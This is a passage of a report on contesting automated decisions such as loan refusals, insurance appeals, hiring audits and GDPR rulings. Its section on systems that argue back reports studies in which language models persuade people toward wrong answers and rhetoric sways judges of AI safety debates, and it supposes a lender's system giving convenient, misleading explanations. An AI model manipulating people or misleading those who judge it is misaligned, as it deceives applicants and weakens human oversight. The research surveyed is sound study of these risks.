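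The lender could truthfully tell the home care aide either that she needed to earn $400 more a month or that it would have approved her if she had been an office clerk. She might respond to the first explanation by looking for extra shifts and to the second by seeing a lawyer, so a lender that wants to avoid complaints will prefer the first.

*"How do I fool you?"* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) suggests that misleading explanations can persuade even people with relevant knowledge. The researchers built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote explanations that replaced these with correlated features. The explanations predicted the model's decisions well. People who had studied law, and who did not want such a model to use race or gender, were much more willing to trust it after reading them. A test of whether an explanation matches a model's behavior may therefore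 miss that the explanation is misleading.

Explanations can also make people accept mistakes when nobody intends to deceive them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions, including some from law school admission tests, with advice from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right.

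In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with the help of a fallible system. People accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers when explanations made those answers much easier to check. Ease of checking probably matters for loans too. An applicant can check a claim that he still owes money on a particular loan, but he can't easily check a claim that people with irregular hours default more often.

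None of the people in these experiments had just been refused a loan. An applicant who has may be more suspicious of the explanation, so the results are better evidence of how a bank's staff or reviewers would respond than of how applicants would.

### Systems that argue back

Unlike a fixed explanation, a language model can answer each of a person's objections as she raises it. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them toward right or wrong answers. The persuader was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was more persuasive in both directions, raising people's scores when it steered them toward right answers and lowering them when it steered them toward wrong ones.

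In a much larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. A lender that trained its system to reduce complaints might unintentionally make the system's explanations less accurate too.

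Two systems arguing against each other should help, because each can expose the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any debate.

But rhetoric can still persuade people to reject a better argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges received a bonus for naming the culprit, so they had a reason to be careful. The systems had the same facts and were told not to invent any. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as unnecessary jargon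 or extra length. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

Liu and colleagues kept only versions of the debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. The study also had too few judges to establish the effect of any one rhetorical device. Still, the debates were fairer than most loan disputes would be, because both sides had equally capable advocates and equal access to the evidence. The home care aide might have to argue alone against a system that has the lender's records. She would do better with an AI advocate of her own, which Leofante and colleagues would allow, but someone would then have to judge between the two systems.

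### A referee outside the system

Diakopoulos describes contestation as an argument over facts and norms that AI systems "can't (and shouldn't) referee themselves". In his idealized version of a dispute, a person learns of a harmful decision, asks for an explanation, considers whether to object, and presents an argument. The system may respond with a justification. Someone other than the system then rules on whether the decision stands.

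The argument rests largely on who has the power to hold organizations to account. Diakopoulos cites research by Pi and colleagues (2026) on dozens of real disputes, in which organizations could deny responsibility, withhold information, blame their staff, or delay. A network of arguments can't make a lender produce its repayment records, but a court or regulator may be able to. Diakopoulos adds that political bodies and the media can put pressure on organizations in different ways.

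The lender also controls the system and has an interest in the result. This objection is much weaker if an independent body runs the AI system that acts as referee. Such a system would probably be good at checking whether the date of birth attached to a credit inquiry matches the applicant's. It would have a weaker claim to decide whether a lender may hold a person's occupation against her, because people who disagree about that have no obvious reason to accept how it ranks the norms.

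Having the same system review its own decision may achieve very little. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law (the law on how people can challenge decisions by public bodies), discusses whether an algorithmic review would repeat the original decision. If a lender reruns the same model on the same data, the result will generally be the same. The reviewer has to be able to change the data, add a fact the model never considered, or question the rule.

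Diakopoulos reports, from work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025), that anyone who adjudicates a dispute needs access to the reasons for the decision and the authority to act on them. A bank employee who sees only an estimate of 58%, on a screen with no button for reversing the refusal, has neither. Formal authority may not be enough if the employee's manager treats every reversal as a mistake. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) urges researchers to study the norms, the situation and the organization's culture as well as the system.

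In the home care aide's case, an outside adjudicator would need her file, the version of the model that refused her, and a way to test how changes to her data affect the result. The adjudicator should be able to request explanations other than the one the lender chose to send, and should decide which side carries the burden of proof. Software could help by setting out the arguments and showing which facts each one depends on.

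The adjudicator could then order the lender to show how often home care aides with permanent contracts repay their loans. If these aides repay as often as office clerks with similar finances, the lender's argument about irregular hours fails in her case, however persuasively its system presented it.

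## Whether people contest decisions and what it gains them

An outside adjudicator can help only people who bring a case, and most people don't. Those who do may feel fairly treated without having gained anything. Studies of contestation often merge the question of whether a chance to challenge a decision makes people feel that the process was fair with the question of whether challenges correct wrong decisions. Experiments can address the first question, but the second requires records of real appeals, and some of the most detailed come from American health insurance.

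### Whether an appeal makes a process seem fair

Psychologists have long found that people care about how someone reached a decision as well as what it was. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) relies on Tom Tyler's work, which holds that people accept decisions when they have a voice, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and an explanation they can follow. An applicant may therefore accept a refusal more readily if somebody has listened to her. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) adds that an explanation may not give people a voice if they cannot contest the decision.

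*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 267 people each read about a bank rejecting a loan application from someone called Kim. The story had 24 versions, which varied in whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. In one kind of appeal, Kim could object and add information, and the original decision-maker would reconsider. In the other, a new person would make a fresh decision from the information Kim had already given.

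Explanations made participants rate the bank's information as fairer, and a right to appeal made them rate its procedure as fairer. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.22 for explanations and 0.14 for appeals. Psychologists usually count both as large effects. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on how fair participants found the procedure.

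The result for appeals is less impressive question by question. The procedure rating averaged seven questions, and the right to appeal had by far its largest effect (0.46) on the one about whether the decision could be corrected, which is close to asking whether an appeal exists. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for whether Kim had a voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the first kind and −0.65 with the second. Ratings for Kim's influence over the outcome stayed below −1 with either kind. Most participants apparently thought that Kim had little say even with an appeal. Those in the group without one also read that the bank had ruled out appeals because of time constraints, which may have annoyed them more than if the bank had said nothing.

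*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that tested several designs for appealing against a social media platform's decision to remove content. None of them improved people's views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control, compared with having no appeal. The two experiments' results may differ because people in the Facebook study wrote appeals, while those in the loan study only read that Kim could make one. Some of the appeals also objected to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation, or the inconsistency of the whole system, and restoring one post would not resolve those complaints.

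Later work gives a more favorable picture of human involvement. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines how different combinations of people and AI affect whether a process seems fair. The resulting doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), reports that human intervention did make decisions seem fairer. People's views depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where its data came from. In Kim's case, the employee looked only at uncertain decisions, and participants may still have thought of the decision-maker as a machine. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) analyzes 3,697 written answers from a German survey about what makes automated decisions fair, and human involvement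 was a common theme there too.

All these studies measure people's impressions, which can mislead. Participants in the loan experiment never learned how often the bank granted appeals. Their ratings would have been the same if the bank had rejected every one, so a bank could improve its reputation for fairness by adding an appeal form and ignoring what people wrote on it. The researchers recognize this danger and say a process should seem fair only when it is fair. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore calls for a remedy and an impartial second look within a set time, as well as the experience of being heard.

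### How many people appeal and how many win

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organization KFF, examines plans that people buy for themselves on the federal HealthCare.gov website. Its figures combine decisions made by insurers' staff and by software. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for treatment within their networks. People appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. Appeals therefore reversed roughly one denial in 900.

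Many insurers also require approval before treatment, called prior authorization. People contest refusals of this approval more often, probably because they are still waiting for care. Members of Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance mainly for older Americans, appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures for the largest insurers, including those that run Medicaid plans for people on low incomes.

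| Decisions | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 81%, in full or in part |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, largest insurers, 2025 | not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid prior authorization, largest insurers, 2025 | not reported | 47% |
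| HealthCare.gov prior authorization, largest insurers, 2025 | not reported | 43% |

People probably give up less readily than the 0.3% suggests. Insurers attributed a quarter of the denials to administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% to lack of medical necessity. A doctor's office can sometimes get paid by filing a new claim, and the old one still counts as denied. But people also miss appeals they could have made. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Only 40% believed they had a right to take a case to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

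### Why the success rate is not the error rate

People who appeal a Medicare Advantage refusal are more likely than others to have strong evidence, a helpful doctor or an expensive treatment at stake, so the 81% reversal rate among appeals can't be applied to all refusals. Since people appealed only 11.5% of refusals, appeals reversed about 9% of the total. If every ruling on appeal was correct, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%, because nobody reconsidered the 88.5% that went unappealed.

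The rulings may not all be correct, either, as insurers may have upheld some refusals that were wrong. KFF also notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the original request lacked a document. In that case, the first refusal may have been reasonable given the information the insurer had.

The same problem affects loans. The invented lender refused 280 people in group B, of whom 40 would have repaid. Suppose two of those 40 appeal and one succeeds. The other 39 still have no loan. If nobody else appeals, the success rate is 50%. If 18 people who would have defaulted also appeal and lose, the rate is 5%. In both cases, 14% of the people the lender refused in group B would have repaid, but the lender could cite the 5% as proof that its system rarely errs, and a critic could cite the 50% to argue that it errs half the time.

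Better reviewers would help little while so few people appeal. If reviewers recognized every good borrower who appealed, they would correct two decisions instead of one. If half of the 40 good borrowers appealed and reviewers still recognized only half of those, they would correct ten.

The lender could estimate how often it makes mistakes by having someone check a random sample of its refusals, whether or not the applicants had complained. This would reveal mistakes in people's files, but the lender could still only estimate how many good borrowers it had refused.

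### What reviewers do with an appeal

The share of appeals that succeed varies widely between insurers. Among the largest insurers in 2025, Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16% of the prior authorization refusals that HealthCare.gov members appealed, while Centene reversed 54%. In Medicaid, the figures ranged from 22% at CVS to 81% at UnitedHealth. Insurers with low reversal rates may have made better initial decisions, or their reviewers may have been stricter. The published figures don't show which, because insurers do not have to report the treatments involved or the reasons for their rulings.

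Insurers may review appeals more carefully when they know that an outsider will see the ones they reject, as the inspector general of the US health department has suggested. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and HealthCare.gov have no such automatic review. Centene's figures fit this theory: it reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 54% on HealthCare.gov, and no more than 48% in Medicaid. But Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage despite the automatic review, and UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid without it. The members and treatments also differ between markets, so the theory is plausible but far from proven.

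These figures don't show whether the reviewers were right. An independent second ruling would help check that, but people rarely ask for one where it isn't automatic. People with HealthCare.gov plans sought outside review of only about 4% of the refusals that insurers upheld, and KFF couldn't calculate how many they won because data were missing. Buijsman describes experiments on recruiters and hotel reviews in which people often ignored good advice from a system or relied on it too much, which gives some reason to doubt reviewers' judgment. But those participants were making first decisions, and a reviewer who has new evidence from an appellant is in a better position.

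A reviewer also has to be very accurate to avoid losing the lender money. Suppose the lender asked a loan officer to reconsider all 280 refusals in group B, and the officer approved half of the 40 good borrowers but also 10% of the 240 people who would default. The 20 good borrowers would earn the lender $20,000, but the 24 who defaulted would cost it $36,000. The lender would make money only if the officer approved 13 or fewer of the people who would default. An officer would probably struggle to do this with only the information the model used, but would have a better chance if they could ask about permanent contracts and stray credit inquiries.

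In the interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, which Yurrita Semperena describes in more detail, participants explained why they preferred a human reviewer. They thought that AI could not change the result, and that a person could deal with unclear situations and answer more than the usual questions. Many wanted the reviewer to be an expert in AI as well. One feared getting a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". The case was imagined, so their answers show what people hope for in a reviewer, not how well reviewers perform.

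### Who is able to contest a decision

In 2019, Australia's government asked for comments on ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyzed the 65 published submissions that discussed this principle or a related idea, such as appeals or compensation. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals. They generally expected it to work as it does for human decisions, and wanted the process to be accessible.

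Most of the submissions came from universities and businesses. Lyons and colleagues point out that vulnerable communities, which automated decisions can affect most, were largely missing, although some organizations wrote on behalf of wider groups. The submissions are therefore good evidence of what organizations that may have to run appeals think about them, but weak evidence of what a person with little money or time would need. Lyons and colleagues cite cost, time and ignorance of one's rights as barriers to legal challenges. Some American states have also failed to tell people that a system had made a decision about them, or how to appeal.

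Appealing to a private company can be just as hard. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had found no instructions for appealing or never received an answer. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Carolina Are looks at people whose content or accounts Instagram and TikTok had removed, including activists, sex educators and sex workers, and finds serious gaps in the platforms' automated appeals. Someone who earns a living through an account can lose income while waiting for a reply.

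Even with a lawyer, people may not be able to contest automated evidence effectively. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defense, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. They asked about software the government uses to help convict people, such as facial recognition and programs that compare a defendant's DNA with a mixed sample from a crime scene. The defenders had trouble finding out how developers had built and tested the software. Judges and jurors tended to accept its results uncritically. Outside experts were hard to find, and defense offices often lacked the money to hire their own.

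The defenders also had little time for each case. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. Until recently, some defenders in New Orleans had to handle more than 19,000 minor cases a year, which left about seven minutes for each client. A lawyer can hardly read a technical report on DNA software in that time, let alone dispute it.

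Several defenders told Jin and Salehi that when a judge let them examine the software closely, prosecutors or the software company withdrew the evidence. This may help the client, but nobody then finds out whether the software works. The next defendant has to challenge it from the beginning, perhaps with a lawyer who has less time.

### Whether the burden falls on the wrong person

These barriers support a broader objection to relying on contestation, which is that it leaves the person harmed by an organization's mistake to discover the mistake, prove it and wait for an answer. The 21 people in the holiday rental interviews wanted the right to contest decisions, but they broadly agreed that correcting an AI system's mistakes was not their responsibility. Many complained of the burden of proving their innocence. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose by contesting a decision,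 even if they won.

The objection is strongest when an organization uses the right to appeal as an excuse for carelessness. If only 5% of wrongly refused borrowers appeal, the lender pays to review very few of its mistakes, and may find that cheaper than building a better system. Simpler appeals would help, and KFF notes that AI tools may assist patients and doctors with them, but whoever files the appeal still has to do the work.

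A representative could do much of that work. Many of the people Yurrita Semperena interviewed wanted an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology and could ask questions for them. For *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held design workshops with people affected by moderation, who also proposed representation, along with better communication and more compassion. The experience of public defenders shows that a right to a representative helps people much less unless the representative has money for experts and a manageable number of cases.

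People can also complain together. The interviewees thought a group could challenge the system itself more effectively than an individual could, because members could compare cases, notice repeated errors, share expertise and attract the press. One said that if others he knew received the same letter, they might form a consortium to discredit the system, but that he would not start with that if he were the only one. People whom a lender refuses do not usually know one another, but an advice center or consumer group could bring them together. Yurrita Semperena suggests that public bodies could fund such groups, provided the groups remain independent of the organizations they challenge.

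Facebook's former "real name" policy shows why people may need to contest decisions as a group. When Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes's account, he was fairly sure that this policy was the cause. But if a company's checks treat certain surnames as fake, each person with such a name can appeal and win, and the checks will still flag others. Together, they could show that the company had to change the checks.

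With automatic review, people don't need to complain. One interviewee wanted the system's output to be "contested by the employees before they send you the letter". Another suggested that the city contact people before issuing a warning, explain why the system had flagged them, and discuss whether it had made a mistake. If it had, staff would stop the system from flagging those people again. If the invented lender asked applicants to confirm their data before refusing them, as Huang and Grote recommend, it could also catch mistakes in the files of people who would never have appealed.

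Reviewing every refusal in depth would cost much more and may defeat the purpose of automating the decisions. Yurrita Semperena notes that public agencies often lack the staff to provide the support people want, and that moving employees from making decisions to reviewing them isn't simple. If a faulty system creates many more disputes than the old process did, reviewing them could cost more than automation saved. A lender could limit the expense by giving automatic reviews only to people close to the threshold, such as the applicant at 58%. But this would miss anyone who fell far below it because of a serious mistake in their file.

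An organization can also learn from the appeals it receives. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for online trust and safety workers, recommends appeals both as a source of information for platforms and as a way to correct mistakes. Suppose the one successful appellant in group B won because the lender's software had merged her file with a stranger's. If the same fault had caused 11 more of the 40 wrongful refusals, the lender could find and reverse those too, so her appeal would lead to 12 corrected decisions.

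This is probably the best answer to the objection, but appeals come disproportionately from people with time, confidence and good records, so a lender that relies on them will mostly hear about faults that affect such people. It would also need to check a random sample of other refusals and investigate why each successful appeal succeeded. The lender has little reason to investigate if giving one woman her loan ends the complaint. The prosecutors who withdrew software evidence had a similar incentive. An outside body could require the lender to record the cause of every reversal and look for other people with the same problem, so that the other 11 would not each have to find the fault themselves.

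## What legal rights to explanation and challenge have delivered

The law largely determines whether a lender must look for the other 11 people, or even consider one woman's appeal. Some laws make organizations publish statistics about how their systems treat groups. New York City has required this for hiring software since 2023. Other laws entitle people to reasons for a decision and a chance to challenge it. The European Union relies more on this approach, through its data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

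### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates certain notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the guidance page of DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law.

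An independent auditor calculates impact ratios, like the invented lender's 0.79, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.40 can keep using the software if it publishes the ratio. The published ratio might help someone sue under discrimination law.

Suppose the home care aide applies for an office job and the software screens her out. On the employer's website she finds an impact ratio of 0.79 for women of her ethnicity. She now knows that the software selects such women less often than the group it selects most often, but not what her own score was, what the software measured, or whether it misread her work history. The city's rules sometimes let an employer rely on data pooled from several companies, so the ratio may not describe the employer that rejected her. She can report an employer that has no audit or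 gave no notice, but the law doesn't entitle her to reasons or to a second look at her application.

Many applicants would not find a ratio. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. An employer that treats the software's score as one consideration among several can conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything.

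The city has not checked these conclusions very well. New York State's comptroller audited its enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticized how the city agency handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, cites the audit as showing that the agency received two complaints in two years and found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The agency agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

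Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people are weak evidence that job applicants were satisfied, because a rejected applicant has little reason to report a missing table when the table would not help her get the job. Stricter enforcement would produce more tables, which researchers and lawyers could use to find employers with wide gaps, but it wouldn't change what the aide could do about her own rejection.

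People who favor independent audits can fairly reply that Local Law 144 is a poor test of their view. The law doesn't require the auditor to find out whether candidates the software rejected could have done the job, and it doesn't require anyone to act on the result. An auditor would have to do much more to use the method that Jung and colleagues applied to police stops, because it compares people who are equally likely to have the outcome in question.

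### Whether a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

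An organization could avoid these duties by arguing that somebody else made the decision. This was the issue in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates people's credit scores and supplies them to banks. A woman whom the court calls OQ asked SCHUFA to give her information about her score and to erase it. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), whether calculating a score counts as an automated decision when a bank, rather than the agency, refuses the loan.

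The CJEU (2023) ruled that a credit score from SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU based its ruling partly on the fact that the woman could otherwise get no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to her because it would not have made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

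The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so SCHUFA must meet one of the three exceptions before it calculates a score that banks will rely on heavily.

If an outside agency had supplied the loan applicant's estimate of 58%, the ruling would let her demand an explanation from that agency. It would help her less if the lender used the agency's score as one of ten inputs to its own model, because the lender might not then draw strongly on it. New York's law also depends on how much a tool influences a decision. In practice, the employer usually decides that in New York, while in Europe a person can ask a regulator or court to examine it.

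The judgment didn't settle OQ's case. SCHUFA told the court it had already erased the disputed score. Michalsons, a South African law firm, notes that the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges still had to decide whether German law contains a valid exemption for credit scoring.

### A €10 phone contract

In a second case, a company delayed explaining its decision even after losing in court. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her the logic behind its assessment. The agency went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. That judgment became final, but the agency gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the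 judgment, decided that the agency had already told her enough.

The scoring company's explanation made little sense. It said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the phone operator had refused her because of an assessment that reached the opposite result.

CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all of this.

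In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and of its result. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. It can't avoid this duty by saying its system is too complex.

| Information at issue | What the CJEU decided |
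|---|---|
| The formula | Sending a complex formula is not enough, because people can't easily understand it |
| A description of every step | This is not enough either, because it isn't concise |
| The data about her | A separate part of Article 15 lets her see her data and check that they are correct |
| Why she had "very good" credit in one result and was refused on another | The agency must explain the difference |
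| Other people's data and trade secrets | The agency must give these to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see |

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide this in advance, because a regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case. A lender that claims secrecy must therefore show the regulator or court what it wants to withhold. The applicant may never see the formula, but someone with the power to demand documents will have examined it. This is close to what Diakopoulos wants, which is an outside referee for such disputes.

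This ruling came more than five years after the judgment in CK's favor, over a contract worth €120 a year, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. Those who don't will benefit only if her case leads companies to change the letters they send.

### An explanation that meets the minimum

The judgment also makes a suggestion that a lender could use to reveal very little. The CJEU wrote that, for a profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

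The invented lender could follow this suggestion by telling the home care aide only that she needed to earn $400 more a month. Huang and Grote warn about this kind of convenient explanation.

The lender would still be taking a legal risk. The CJEU said only that the Vienna court could accept such an explanation. It also held that the main purpose of the right is to let people state their view and contest the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, likewise states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. An explanation that steers the aide away from her best objection arguably fails that test. But she can't tell from the letter what the lender omitted, so she is unlikely to complain. A regulator could find out by comparing a sample of letters with the model.

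She would do better to ask for her data, because the GDPR lets her see her file and have the stranger's inquiries corrected. This right applies whether a computer or a person made the decision, and it is probably the most useful one she has for that complaint.

Her objection to the use of her occupation is harder to pursue. The lender has to explain the principles it applied, but the CJEU did not require it to show that they are good ones. Article 22 lets her contest the decision but does not specify what a reviewer must consider or when the lender must change the decision. An employee could read her objection, reply that occupation predicts default, and confirm the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues think European law arguably already entitles people to stronger evidence that a decision was wrong, but the CJEU did not recognise that entitlement in CK's case.

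### What regulators have done with complaints

Most people can't spend years in court, so they depend heavily on regulators. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case. According to its announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), without any human involvement Uber temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates these practices to between 2018 and 2022.

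The case shows what people can do by complaining together, since a driver acting alone could not easily have kept an investigation going for six years. In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its main European office in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

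Newman (2026) reports in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* that Uber also gave the drivers too little information to understand and challenge the decisions, and that its appeals could take several more years. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters it would appeal the regulator's decision and that its policies include human review.

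CNIL announced a fine but no reinstatement or compensation, and drivers don't receive the money from a fine. A driver whom Uber wrongly removed in 2019 would have to claim compensation separately. The fine may do more for drivers in future, because a company that expects such fines has a good reason to hire human reviewers. At an assumed cost of €50,000 a year per reviewer, a fine of €825 million would pay for about 16,500 years of review. It is unclear whether those reviewers would overturn many decisions.

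Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, handled a much smaller complaint about a refused loan. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian post office, had applied to Deutsche Bank for a loan through a portal for post office staff. According to *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026), she complained in January 2024 that when the bank refused her, it entered her existing debts and net income on a platform that colleagues could see. She asked both companies to erase her data.

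In October 2026 the Garante fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000. The two companies had described each other in their contracts as mere data processors, but the Garante found that each was using applicants' data for its own purposes. Their privacy notices should therefore have told applicants that both companies received the data. The Garante rejected Poste's argument that it had kept its notice short because of "privacy fatigue", people's tiredness of reading such notices.

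The woman got some of what she wanted. Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane* (2026) reports that both companies erased her data during the investigation, and that the bank told its staff to limit the personal and credit details in messages about loans. Poste updated its notice, and the bank has six months to correct its own.

The applicant did not get a ruling on the refusal. In Contestability's note *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026), the researcher Kerry Thornhill points out that the Garante didn't find that the decision was automated, discuss Articles 15 or 22, or assess whether the reasons the applicant received were adequate. According to the bank, applicants hear only the outcome, through Poste, and never see the analysis of their creditworthiness. Thornhill argues that an applicant must know which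 institution decided before she can ask the right one for an explanation. A notice naming both institutions would help.

The bank's platform had a free-text field in which it could tell Poste why it had refused someone, so that Poste could explain the refusal to the applicant. In this case, the bank's entry showed the applicant's colleagues that she had debts. If staff now write less in the field, they will protect applicants' privacy, but Poste may have less to tell applicants about why they were refused. The bank could avoid this conflict by sending its reasons directly to the applicant.

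The Garante can impose larger fines when a practice affects more people. Datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, reports that the Garante fined the bank Intesa Sanpaolo €17.6 million, about €7 per customer, for unlawfully processing the data of about 2.4 million customers in connection with their transfer to a digital bank.

### Newer rights

Some newer laws cover decisions that Article 22 may not, because a person took part in them. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since November 20, 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, express their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve the system's recommendation. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, and the lender carries out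 the review itself. After two weeks, it is too early to know how many refusals these reviews will reverse.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization relies on a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. High-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment. The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such an explanation, and it doesn't include a right to have the decision reversed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for credit and hiring. This would arguably delay Article 86 too, because those rules determine which systems count as high-risk.

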